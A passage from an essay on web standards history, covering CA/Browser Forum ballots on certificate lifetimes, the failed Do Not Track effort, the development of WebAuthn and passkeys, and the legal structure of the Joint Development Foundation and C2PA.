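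TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) puts Let's Encrypt's share of the certificates issued in the four weeks to 19 June at 54.5%, ahead of Google Trust Services at 13.5%. That share is more believable than the report's total of 4.55 billion certificates, which would mean that Let's Encrypt issued nearly 90 million a day, around ten times the six to ten million it reports. The discrepancy is probably because the same certificate appears in several logs.

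This success makes it even harder to remove a large certificate authority. Programs that use ACME could in principle switch to another authority that supports it, but nobody has tried moving 750 million websites that way.

### Five votes on how long a certificate may last

Let's Encrypt limited its certificates to 90 days, partly to push website owners towards automation. Other authorities were selling certificates that lasted up to 39 months, and some in the 2000s had lasted six or eight years. Browser makers wanted all certificates to have shorter lifetimes. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, they needed two thirds of the authorities to agree, not counting abstentions.

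| Ballot | Maximum lifetime | Proposer | Authorities (yes–no–abstain) | Browser makers (yes–no–abstain) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185, February 2017 | 398 days | Google | 1–24–3 | 2–2–1 | Failed |
| 193, March 2017 | 825 days | Entrust | 24–0–3 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| SC22, September 2019 | 398 days | Google | 11–20–2 | 7–0–0 | Failed |
| SC31, July 2020 | 398 days, among other rules | Google | 15–4–1 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
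| SC-081v3, April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | Apple | 25–0–5 | 4–0–0 | Passed |

Let's Encrypt was the only certificate authority to vote for the CA/Browser Forum's Ballot 185. Cisco, one of its first funders, voted against it. Browser makers were also divided. Google and Mozilla voted yes, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 voted no, and Apple abstained.

Three weeks later Entrust, a certificate seller, proposed a limit of 825 days, a little over two years, with support from fellow sellers Comodo, DigiCert and GlobalSign. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) says the failed vote had revealed a consensus for that figure. The ballot passed, Mozilla was the only browser maker to abstain, and the limit took effect in March 2018.

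When Google tried again in 2019, every browser maker that voted was in favour. But only 11 of the authorities voting yes or no (35%), including Sectigo, supported the change, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* failed.

### Apple acts alone

Apple decided to enforce the change through its own root program instead of proposing a third ballot. Its representative Clint Wilson recalled the two defeats and announced the decision at a Forum meeting in February 2020. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record that certificates issued from 1 September would be limited to 398 days. Safari had about 18% of the browser market, but the security blogger Scott Helme judged that this was enough for Apple to impose the limit alone.

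DigiCert's Dean Coclin (2020) explained in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* that Apple would treat each longer certificate as a policy violation, for which it could stop trusting the authority altogether. The rule therefore covered even certificates for servers that no Apple device visits. Some authorities had thought that Apple would merely reject longer certificates, leaving them free to sell two-year certificates for such servers. Coclin himself had drafted a reply to an enquirer along those lines before other members corrected him.

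Google adopted the same limit for Chrome. In July Mozilla said that it intended to follow even if the Forum voted against it, and that every certificate authority in its program already planned to comply by September (Mozilla, *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days*, 2020).

The Forum voted a week later, in July 2020. In 2019 a "no" vote had kept two-year certificates on sale, but this time it could not. Google presented the new ballot as an administrative cleanup that would copy several root programs' separate requirements into the common rules, where auditors would check them and authorities could find them in one place. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) passed with support from 79% of the authorities that voted yes or no. The Greek authority HARICA, which had abstained in 2019, voted yes but called the ballot "overloaded" and the 398-day limit controversial (Zacharopoulos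 (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*).

The individual votes suggest that opponents were resigned to the proposal more than persuaded by it. Of the 20 authorities that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. Five earlier supporters also did not vote. If all 13 non-voters had voted as they did in 2019, the ballot would have won 20 of 32 votes, or 63%, and failed.

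Apple's decision resembles the mix of committee and market that Farrell and Saloner analysed, in which a firm breaks the committee's deadlock by acting alone. But the firms in their analysis wanted a common standard more than they wanted to win, whereas the losing side here could not refuse to comply.

### Fear of the browsers or cheaper renewal

In April 2025, no certificate authority opposed a 47-day limit. Ten of the 24 that had rejected a 398-day limit in 2017 voted for it, counting Comodo and Sectigo, its later name, as one authority. One possible explanation is that they had learned that browser makers would get shorter limits anyway. Google had already been promoting a 90-day limit. The *Certificate Validity Survey*, a 2019 questionnaire about ballot SC22, described 90 days as Google's eventual target.

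The abstentions fit this explanation. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, called the final step to 47 days too drastic but abstained, which had no effect on the result under the Forum's rules. An authority that thought it could stop the change would more likely have voted no.

The other explanation is that automation had made it easy to replace certificates often. Automation had certainly changed the sellers' business. DigiCert charged an annual subscription however often a customer replaced a certificate, and sold software to automate the work, including for certificates that name an organisation (Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*). Sectigo, which sells similar software, endorsed Apple's proposal. Such sellers lose little from shorter lifetimes and may gain from them.

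The timing counts against automation as the explanation for 2020. Let's Encrypt was already the largest authority when SC22 failed, and ten months is too short for renewal to have become much easier. Apple's policy did change in those months. The two explanations are harder to separate for 2025. Browser makers could probably have imposed a limit in any case, but 47 days would have been unworkable without software to renew certificates. Apple also gave the industry four years to prepare. Helme attributes the lopsided result largely to Apple's willingness to revise its proposal after hearing from the industry.

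Renewal had become easy mainly for the authorities, though. Many of their customers still renewed certificates by hand, and customers have no vote in the Forum.

### The schedule and the case for it

| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | An authority may reuse a domain check for | Longest time from check to expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the 2025 vote | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
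| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The 47-day limit is the sum of a 31-day month, 15 days for half a month, and one spare day. The last column adds the previous two because an authority may issue a full-length certificate on the final day that an old check remains valid. Under the 825-day rule, a certificate could still be in use up to four and a half years after the check.

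The gap matters because the facts in a certificate can change after they are checked. If someone sells a domain name, they can use their old certificate to impersonate the new owner until the certificate expires. Revocation is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if somebody notices the problem, the authority revokes the certificate, and the browser checks for the revocation. Apple argued in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that revocation often fails at one of these steps, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

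Short lifetimes also speed up the replacement of weak cryptography. According to Mozilla, retiring certificates that used the hash function MD5 took five years, and retiring those that used its successor, SHA-1, took three, because the certificates lasted that long.

Expiry protects much less against a fast attacker. The attack on DigiNotar became public about seven weeks after the first false certificate was issued, so under a 47-day limit that certificate would have expired only a few days earlier. The intruder could also have issued a replacement.

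### What website operators object to

The authorities that abstained relayed many of the operators' complaints. Japan Registry Services doubted that everyone could meet the timetable. SECOM, also Japanese, said it could not explain to customers why 47 days was better than 90. IdenTrust supported automation for certificates that cover only a domain name but saw no security benefit in shortening other certificates further. Because browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a small one for an unencrypted page, TWCA feared that some websites would give up encryption, a concern that Helme dismisses.

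The worry is that failed renewals will cause outages. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 certificates and 2% of its renewals fail (an invented rate). With 398-day certificates, it renews about 920 times a year and has about 18 failures. With 47-day certificates, it renews about 7,800 times a year and has about 155. To have no more failures than before, it would have to cut its failure rate to about 0.24%, which is hard to imagine if it manages renewals with spreadsheets and calendar reminders.

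Software may be able to handle the frequent renewals that the 2029 limit will require. Aas and colleagues found in 2019 that 2.2% of the top million websites using Let's Encrypt were serving an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all encrypted sites, even though Let's Encrypt's users had to renew far more often. But these users had chosen an automated service, and the 2029 limit will also apply to organisations that have avoided automation or run equipment that does not support it.

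### After the first step

The large sellers switched early. DigiCert began issuing 199-day certificates on 24 February 2026, and Sectigo chose 12 March as the cut-off for one-year certificates, according to Sectigo's *Keeping an eye on the TLS clock*.

A July survey of 500 senior IT and security managers for Sectigo found that 61% had suffered a certificate-related outage or other incident in the past year. The same proportion automated half or fewer of their renewals, and only 4% automated more than 90%. Yet 40% called themselves very prepared for monthly renewal because they already had automation (Zorz 2026, *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*). In a DigiCert survey, 34% of companies reported an outage from an expired certificate, and nearly a quarter of respondents put the cost of their worst incident above $250,000 (Pogorelec 2026, *Certificate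 failures can cost firms over $250,000*).

Both sponsors sell products that address the problem, and neither survey measures the effect of the new limit. A 200-day certificate issued on 15 March did not expire until 1 October, months after Sectigo's respondents had answered, so the incidents they reported mostly reflect the old limit. The new rule does seem to have changed plans, since 73% of those managers intended to automate more because of it. The share who said they kept a complete list of their public certificates also rose, from 28% in 2025 to 62%.

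Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificate lifetimes ahead of the schedule, to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in 2028. Programs that get their renewal dates from Let's Encrypt will adjust automatically, but Markovic (2026), in *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days*, notes that those set to renew at a fixed interval need updating. A program that renews a 64-day certificate every 80 days would leave its website with an expired certificate for more than two weeks.

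The argument about replacing weak cryptography became pressing in December 2026. Portnoy and Warren (2026), in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*, wrote that that week's news about encryption algorithms called for an urgent industry response, and that EFF was preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains. The shorter lifetimes had only begun to help, because one-year certificates issued just before the March deadline remain valid until mid-April 2027. No certificate can use a new algorithm until authorities and browsers both support it. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are so large that they slow connections and cause some to fail, so Let's Encrypt is building a system in which one signature covers a batch of certificates. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is funding the work with more than €1 million through the end of 2027.

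## 2011 to 2026: Two W3C efforts, one abandoned and one that became passkeys

Browser makers could force certificate authorities to accept shorter lifetimes because an authority has little to sell once browsers reject its certificates. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had no such power over advertisers in 2011, when they joined a W3C working group trying to let people opt out of online tracking. The project, Do Not Track, closed in January 2019 because too few websites had adopted it. All four companies also helped develop Web Authentication, the standard behind passkeys, which W3C published less than seven weeks later.

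### A request that changes nothing in the browser

In October 2007 a group of American advocacy organisations proposed a Do Not Track list, modelled on the national list of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. Advertisers would have told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which domains they used for tracking, and users could have downloaded the list. The idea made no progress until July 2010, when the FTC's chairman told the Senate that he wanted industry to run such a program. An FTC report that December repeated the call. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) says the report prompted browser makers to take the idea seriously. By April 2011 Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple had added a version of it to their browsers. Google followed in late 2012.

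The browser makers replaced the list with a signal. When a browser requests a page, it can add the line "DNT: 1" to say that the user prefers not to be tracked, or "DNT: 0" to say that the user allows tracking. If the browser sends neither, the user has stated no preference. In the final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, Fielding and Singer (2019) write that the signal adds eight bytes to each request and concede that it does not protect privacy on its own. The advertiser's server still receives the request, along with any cookie that identifies the browser, and the advertiser has to choose to stop recording.

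A website could reply by stating whether it tracked people, which rules it followed and where to find an audit. A companion document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), sets out the rules as practices that a website "may claim" to follow.

### What counted as tracking

Fielding and Singer define tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across several contexts, or keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context is a set of websites or pages under the same control. Suppose someone reads a newspaper's website and then visits a shoe shop's, and the same advertising network places ads on both. The network knows which articles she read and which shoes she looked at, so by this definition it is tracking her. The newspaper knows only which articles she read, and it isn't tracking her as long as it keeps its records to itself.

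The working group took years to get that far. At a W3C workshop at Princeton in April 2011, nearly a hundred people tried to settle the meaning by humming for one of three options: all tracking, only tracking for targeted advertising, or a broad definition with exceptions. The hums were about equally loud, though nobody objected to the compromise as a starting point. One participant later complained to Tene and Hughes that the group was deciding by who could "hum louder" when billions of dollars were at stake.

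Privacy advocates thought collecting the data was wrong in itself. Advertising companies said they needed the data for many purposes. Their umbrella group, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), already ran a program that let people opt out by clicking an icon on an ad.

By March 2014 the working group had held 105 conference calls, most of them ninety minutes long, and eight meetings in person. It had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts. W3C charged large companies more than $68,000 to take part, while the invited experts paid no fee but had to donate their time. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who was an invited expert until he resigned in 2013, told Tene and Hughes that advertisers had packed the group to make it hard to reach any agreement they disliked. Another privacy advocate, Alexander Hanff, said that delay was a victory for the industry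 because tracking continued in the meantime. Some industry participants were more worried about their rivals, whom they suspected of using the standard to gain a competitive advantage.

Tene and Hughes interviewed only six people and quote Mayer, who had taken a side, far more than anyone else. But the incentives he describes are plausible. In Farrell and Saloner's committee model, both firms want a standard and lose something if they never agree. Advertisers were content with things as they were, so they could hold out indefinitely.

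### Microsoft switches it on

The DAA made one concession at a White House event in February 2012, when it promised to honour the signal within a year, according to the Benton Institute's *Do Not Track 2.0*. At the time, users had to find the setting and switch it on themselves, and most people never change their browser settings.

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the "DNT: 1" signal unless the user turned it off. Microsoft's *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy* (2012) argues that sharing information in return for more personalized ads should be a conscious choice. It also admits that nobody had yet agreed how websites should respond to the signal, and that Microsoft's own advertising business did not respond to it.

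The default mattered so much because it affected how much revenue advertising networks would lose by honouring the signal. To use invented figures, suppose a network earns twice as much from a targeted ad as from an untargeted one. If 10% of users send the signal, honouring it costs the network 5% of its revenue. If a popular browser sends it by default and the share rises to 40%, the network loses 20%.

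The same day, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, called the decision a step backwards for consumer choice (IAB's *"Do Not Track" Set to "On" By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012)). Advertising groups said the decision made the standard effectively worthless, and many said they no longer intended to honour the signal (Silicon UK's *Microsoft Reverses Position On 'Do Not Track'*). The makers of Apache, a popular web server, set it to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10.

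Some privacy advocates also opposed Microsoft. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Not Backing Down On IE10 'Do Not Track' By Default* reports that Mayer, Tom Lowenthal of Mozilla and Peter Eckersley of EFF, who was then also working on what became Let's Encrypt, wrote in a draft that only the user should switch the signal on. The final specification kept their rule. If a browser sends the signal for everyone, a website cannot tell who objects to tracking and has an excuse to ignore them all. The rule also suited advertisers. A missing signal from someone who has never opened the settings is just as poor a guide to what they want, but the specification lets websites interpret it as they see fit, subject to local law.

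Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015, explaining that websites could otherwise argue that the signal did not reflect users' preferences (Microsoft, 2015). Tene and Hughes think the default may have killed an already stagnant process, but the timing suggests it did less damage. The dispute over the definition began a year before the default, and advertisers did not start honouring the signal after Microsoft removed the default.

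### The advertisers leave

In July 2013 the DAA proposed a narrower standard. It would have limited how companies kept the addresses of the pages a person visited, but let them continue to collect and use general interests such as "interested in travel" (Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013)). People who did not want targeted ads would have had to use the DAA's separate opt-out, according to Out-Law News' *Targeted advertising to be subject to 'do not track' standard*. The working group rejected the proposal. Mayer resigned soon afterwards because he saw no viable path to consensus.

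The DAA withdrew on 17 September. In its letter to W3C, Mastria (2013) listed what the working group had failed to settle after two years: the harm it was trying to prevent, the meaning of "tracking", the limits on unique identifiers and the effect of a user's choice. He also accused Peter Swire, a law professor who had co-chaired the group until August, of throwing out W3C's procedures. In a message quoted by Hobaugh (2013), Swire replied that the DAA had picked his actions as "the most convenient excuse" for leaving. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* blamed the DAA, and said the work would have finished a year earlier if Google, Yahoo and the big advertising companies had wanted it to.

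Some of the associations on the DAA's board stayed in the group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. W3C continued the work and published a near-final specification of the signal in August 2015. By 2018 every major browser could send it, and the group was trying to make it useful for recording consent under European privacy law (W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018)). Websites still did not adopt it. Jia (2019) announced the group's closure on 17 January 2019, and Apple removed the signal from Safari the next month. According to the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020), the setting could even help websites recognise a particular browser, which would make tracking slightly easier.

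IAPP's *Do Not Track 2.0* had identified tracker-blocking software and data protection regulators as two threats that might change advertisers' minds. Mayer similarly said in AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track* that browser technology had shifted the leverage to consumers. Safari and Firefox later blocked many trackers by default, which works whether or not an advertiser has promised anything. But the Do Not Track specifications never made blocking the penalty for ignoring the signal.

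### How the FIDO Alliance began

Passkeys grew out of a sales pitch to PayPal by Ramesh Kesanupalli, who worked for Validity, a maker of fingerprint sensors. He wanted PayPal to accept fingerprints on its website. PayPal's security chief, Michael Barrett, was interested but wanted an industry standard that would work with any supplier's sensor, so Kesanupalli approached rival sensor companies and computer makers. Their discussions produced the basic design, in which the fingerprint stays on the device and unlocks a cryptographic key stored there. The device then proves to the website that it holds the key (FIDO Alliance).

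Six companies founded the FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance in summer 2012: PayPal, Lenovo, Validity, the chipmaker Infineon, the voice-recognition company Agnitio and the start-up Nok Nok Labs. They launched it publicly in February 2013 with *Lenovo, Nok Nok Labs, PayPal, and Validity Lead an Open Industry Alliance* (2013).

Google had been working separately with Yubico, which makes small USB security keys. Their design kept the password and added a key that the user plugs in and touches. The alliance took on this project in April 2013 and published both designs in December 2014. The Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) replaced the password, and Universal 2nd Factor (U2F) supplemented it. The two camps were in much the same position as Netscape and Microsoft with SSL and PCT, but the alliance put off choosing between the designs. This left it without a single standard for several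 years but kept Google and the founders in the same organisation.

Neither design could reach most people without browser support. The alliance submitted a combined design for the web to W3C in late 2015, and W3C formed a working group in early 2016 under its royalty-free patent policy. The resulting standard, Web Authentication, became a W3C Recommendation on 4 March 2019. Its editors came from companies in both camps, including Nok Nok Labs, Google and Yubico, as well as from Microsoft and Mozilla. The alliance kept control of the companion protocol that computers use to communicate with phones and security keys.

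### A registration and a login

When a customer registers with a bank whose website is bank.example, the following happens:

1. The bank sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, and its domain name.
2. The browser checks that the page really comes from bank.example and passes the request to an authenticator, which is the phone, computer or USB key that will hold the secret.
3. The customer approves with a fingerprint, a face scan, a PIN or a touch.
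4. The authenticator creates a new pair of keys and files the secret one under bank.example.
5. The authenticator returns the public key, and the bank stores it with the customer's account.

To log in later:

1. The bank sends a new challenge.
2. The browser notes the challenge and the address of the page it is showing, and asks the authenticator for a key filed under bank.example.
3. The customer approves.
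4. The authenticator signs a message that covers the challenge and the address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

Suppose a criminal builds a copy of the bank's website at bank-login.example and emails the customer a link. If the bank uses a password and a one-time code from a phone app, the customer types both into the fake page and the criminal enters them on the real one before the code expires. Web Authentication doesn't rely on the customer to notice the fake address. The criminal can still fetch a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it to the customer's browser, but the authenticator has no key for bank-login.example. If the fake page asks for the bank.example key instead, the browser refuses because the page doesn't belong to that domain. If a faulty browser let the request through but recorded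 the address correctly, the signed message would contain the fake site's address and the bank would reject it.

A thief who breaks into the bank's database finds only public keys, which can't be used to log in. Each website also gets a different key, so two websites can't compare keys to find out that they share a customer.

Web Authentication doesn't stop malicious software on the customer's computer from taking over a session after the login. A bank that accepts a password as a fallback is still open to phishing. Web Authentication also depends on the certificate system. An attacker with a false certificate and control of the network, like the one who used DigiNotar's certificate in Iran, could intercept the connection between the customer and the bank and relay a valid login.

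### What Google found with its own staff

Google tested security keys on its own workforce, which CyberScoop put at more than 50,000 people. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, analyses a two-year deployment that began inside the company and reports that the keys improved both security and user satisfaction. A summary of the same paper by Czeskis and Schilder (2016) describes the devices as "not encumbered by patents", which mattered because Google wanted other companies to make them.

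Before 2017, Google employees could log in with one-time codes from a phone app. Google then required everyone to use security keys. Security Boulevard's *Google Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing* (2018) reported that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. Yubico, which sells the keys, also mentions no confirmed account takeovers.

This was not a controlled experiment, because Google gave keys to everyone and kept no comparison group on codes. It may have improved its other defences at the same time, and it could count only the takeovers it detected. The result is still believable, because Google's staff are an obvious target and a key bound to a web address resists phishing that can defeat a one-time code. But Google could give every employee a device and replace lost ones, which consumer websites cannot do.

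### From security keys to passkeys

A consumer whose only key is stored on a phone loses access to the account if the phone is lost. Fixing this required help from the companies that make the phones. Apple joined the FIDO Alliance in early 2020, and in May 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly promised that people would be able to use their keys on all their devices, including new ones, without registering again at every website. They also promised that people would be able to use a phone to log in on a nearby computer, whatever operating system or browser it ran.

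The companies called the keys passkeys. Apple built them into iOS 16 and the matching versions of its other operating systems, according to MacRumors' *FIDO Alliance Working on Making Passkeys Portable Across Platforms* (2024). Apple's and Google's password managers copy a user's passkeys, in encrypted form, to that user's other devices. This makes passkeys practical for ordinary people but slightly weakens the original design, because someone who takes over the user's Apple or Google account may obtain the keys.

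The alliance also runs a conformance program, in which a manufacturer tests its product with the alliance's software and then shows that it works with other companies' products. A separate program for fingerprint and face sensors uses accredited independent laboratories to measure how well a sensor recognises people and resists fakes (Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance*). Shamas (2026), the alliance's marketing chief, writes that the alliance had certified just over 100 products by 2016.

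In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use. Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use* gave an earlier estimate of 3 billion. In the alliance's 2026 survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 90% had heard of passkeys and 75% had enabled at least one. The 2025 figures were 74% and 69%, but that survey covered only about 1,300 people in five countries (BetaNews' *Research confirms consumers are turning to passkeys to protect their accounts*), so much of the apparent growth may come from the change in sample.

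*The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for the bias of interviewing people online. Someone who has enabled one passkey may rarely use it, and the website may still accept the old password. The figures show that passkeys have become common, but not how much phishing has fallen.

### Moving passkeys to another company

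Critics objected that passkeys tied people to one company. A password is easy to copy from one phone to another, but for years there was no standard way to move a passkey from Apple's password manager to Google's. Someone who switched from an iPhone to an Android phone might have had to create a new passkey for each website.

The FIDO Alliance acknowledged the problem in October 2024, when it published two draft specifications. Until then, it said, people who changed password managers often had to move their passwords in unencrypted files. The Credential Exchange Format describes how to write passkeys and passwords so that another program can read them. The Credential Exchange Protocol covers the encrypted transfer (Delitz, 2025, *WebAuthn Credential Exchange Protocol (CXP) & Format (CXF)*). Apple, Google, Microsoft and several independent password managers contributed to the drafts.

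The alliance approved the format in August 2025. The protocol was not finished, so at first people could move passkeys only between apps on the same device (1Password). Apple added import and export to its version 26 operating systems, and in September 2025 Bitwarden, an independent password manager, became one of the first to exchange passkeys with Apple's app (Biometric Update's *Bitwarden among first to implement FIDO credential exchange standards on iOS 26*). Google added support to Android in July 2026 through an update to Google Play Services (Shic, in *Security vendors join forces to make passkeys more portable for everyone*).

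An iPhone owner who buys an Android phone can therefore move passkeys from Apple's manager to Bitwarden on the old phone, let Bitwarden copy them to the new one, and then move them to Google's manager. Both apps in a transfer have to support the specifications, and not all apps do. A customer of Proton Pass, another password manager, complained in *Support FIDO Alliance Passkey Import/Export Standard (iOS/macOS 26+)* that the missing feature was "a hard blocker" for anyone wanting to switch to Proton Pass.

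So the criticism was largely right in 2022 and is much weaker now. The order of events fits Farrell and Simcoe's point that firms keep their options open where they have an edge. Apple, Google and Microsoft promised in 2022 that passkeys would follow users across their devices, but about four more years passed before Apple and Google both made it easy to move passkeys to a competitor.

### Agents that act for a user

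A passkey login shows that a person approved it at that moment. An AI agent that books a flight may act while its owner is asleep, and giving it the owner's passkey would let it do anything the owner can. The airline needs to know which customer the agent acts for and what that customer has allowed.

In April 2026 the alliance announced a working group on this problem. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it, and members from Amazon, Google and Okta are vice-chairs (Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair a second group, which is writing payment specifications. The group started from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and from Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to let users authorise and control what an agent does for them (FIDO Alliance).

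Both groups were still at work in September 2026, according to *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026). That month Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved how to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction. Agents were already shopping on people's behalf by then, so companies may build products around their own methods before a standard exists, as Netscape and Microsoft did with encryption.

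### Where the two projects differed

| Condition | Do Not Track | FIDO and Web Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Weak: users bore most of the harm from tracking | Partly: people reuse passwords, so a theft at one website endangers others |
| Profit elsewhere | No: advertisers were being asked to give up revenue | Yes for most members, who sell phones, software or payments |
| Settled patents | Yes, under W3C's policy | Yes, under W3C's policy for the web standard |
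| Checkable compliance | No: outsiders cannot see what an advertiser records | Yes: the website checks a signature at every login |
| Power to exclude | Unused: browsers could block trackers but did not tie this to the signal | Partly: a website can refuse a login, but rarely needs to punish anyone |
| Outside pressure | Yes: the FTC and the White House | Yes: criminals who steal passwords |

The two projects differ most in whether firms made their profits elsewhere and whether compliance could be checked, and less sharply in whether firms shared a loss. Both had settled patents and outside pressure, so those two conditions are not enough. Do Not Track arguably had stronger political backing, yet the DAA broke a promise it had made at the White House.

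It is harder to judge how much the power to exclude matters. Passkeys succeeded with little use of it, perhaps because a faulty authenticator, like faulty TLS software, simply doesn't work. Do Not Track needed it far more, because advertisers lost nothing by ignoring the signal.

The six conditions do not cover whether a firm benefits from adopting a standard alone, which may also have mattered. A bank that adopts passkeys can reduce its own fraud even if no other bank does, whereas an advertising network that honours Do Not Track alone loses revenue to its competitors. Passkeys could therefore spread one website at a time, while Do Not Track needed many rivals to accept a loss together. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference in outcome is due to this and how much to the conditions in the table.

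## 2015 to 2026: Ready-made legal terms and the content provenance standard

Web Authentication was developed inside W3C, which already had a staff, a process and a patent policy. Rivals who want to work outside such a body have to create one first, and their lawyers must agree on who votes, who pays and what happens to patents. According to Rudin (2026) in *Coffee & Standards*, this usually takes three to nine months, and the resulting agreements all look the same. David Rudin, a lawyer at Microsoft, founded the Joint Development Foundation (JDF) to avoid that delay. It opened in May 2015 with a group writing 3MF, a file format for 3D printing.

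The simplest alternative to JDF is a contract that every company signs. Rudin thinks this works for perhaps eight to twelve companies. A contract can't hold money, and changing it generally requires everyone to sign again, which gives each company a veto. A new corporation solves both problems but needs bylaws, non-profit status and annual filings.

JDF offers an existing Delaware corporation divided into legally separate compartments, one per project. Rudin borrowed this arrangement from property law. A company that joins one project owes nothing under another project's patent terms. The founders of a project fill in a charter and choose copyright and patent terms from a menu, but they can't rewrite those terms. Rudin says this is deliberate, because it keeps lawyers from holding up the engineers. It can also help small firms. Joint Development Foundation (2015) quotes the finance chief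 of FIT AG, a small company in the 3MF group, as saying that he could not otherwise have taken part as an equal of four large American corporations.

The foundation can also submit specifications for approval as international standards, a right it gained in May 2020, according to TechNewsWorld's *Linux Foundation Joins Ranks of International Standards Submitters*. The specifications go to the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, and national standards bodies then vote on the text. Approval matters commercially because trade agreements favour international standards in government purchasing.

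The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced on 11 December 2018 that JDF was joining it (Olin, 2018, *The Joint Development Foundation Joins the Linux Foundation Family*). JDF's best-known project is the Alliance for Open Media, whose AV1 video format Netflix and YouTube use. Its other projects include Overture Maps and SPDX, a format for listing software components. By June 2025 JDF had 36 projects, more than 500 member organisations and six specifications that had become international standards, according to the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Celebrates 10 Years of High-Impact Open Standards Innovation* (2025).

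### What C2PA's members sign

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard behind Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a picture, video or sound recording came from and how people have edited it. Its members sign a Joint Development Foundation form with the chosen boxes ticked. The agreement renews automatically each year.

| Level | Yearly fee | What the member may do |
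|---|---|---|
| Steering Member | $27,000 | Sit on the steering committee and vote in any working group |
| General Member | $5,000 | Vote in any working group |
| Contributor | $0 | Work in groups the committee chooses, without a vote if consensus fails |

The two paying levels also require separate membership in the Linux Foundation. The foundation keeps 9% of the first $1 million the project receives each year and 6% of the rest.

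The steering committee runs the project and gives final approval to specifications. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs votes from three quarters of the companies that attended at least half of the last four meetings. Each company has one vote. With all six founders eligible to vote, any two could have blocked a decision. The same majority can expel a company or close the project.

The working group writes the text. Its scope is to define what information a record may contain, how to store it, how to reveal tampering and how to recover a record missing from a file. The scope also includes "Establish a trust framework", but does not specify who should be trusted. Anyone may copy and adapt the finished text if they credit the source.

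C2PA chose W3C's 2004 royalty-free patent terms. Rudin observes that most patent promises in standards will never reach a court, and that familiar terms can achieve more than better-drafted ones that nobody recognises. But the JDF form gives participants more time to exclude a patent. W3C sets its main deadline 150 days after the first draft, whereas a C2PA participant can exclude a patent at any point before final approval. A company could therefore let the others build the draft around its patent, then exclude the patent near the end. The chair has to publish the exclusion, so the committee could still order a redesign, but this would delay the standard.

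A company may leave the group at any time by giving written notice, but its patent promise still covers anything in the draft 45 days earlier. If it leaves on 15 June, it must still license what the draft contained on 1 May, but not a feature the group added on 20 May.

The antitrust clause forbids members to discuss prices, distribution or the division of customers, but leaves them free to build competing products. It also states that no member is "obligated to announce or market any products or services" based on the project. A company that signs the agreement therefore takes on patent obligations but doesn't have to use the standard.

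### The founders and the companies that came later

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic launched C2PA in February 2021. According to C2PA (2021), the coalition merged the technical work of two projects. Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative aimed to let creators claim authorship, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, aimed to protect news from forgery. The founders had their own reasons to want a standard: the BBC needed audiences to recognise its real reports, Truepic's business was provenance, and Adobe could add the feature to its editing software.

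The ready-made terms saved time. In the Linux Foundation's *Going Beyond Source Code in 2021* (2021), Andy Parsons of Adobe said that the templates had made setting up the legal entity very quick, and that the group had a draft in about eight months. Version 1 of the C2PA standard came out in January 2022, eleven months after the launch, while TLS took more than two and a half years from its working group's first official meeting. The comparison is rough, because C2PA's founders had far less technology already in customers' hands to defend than Netscape and Microsoft did.

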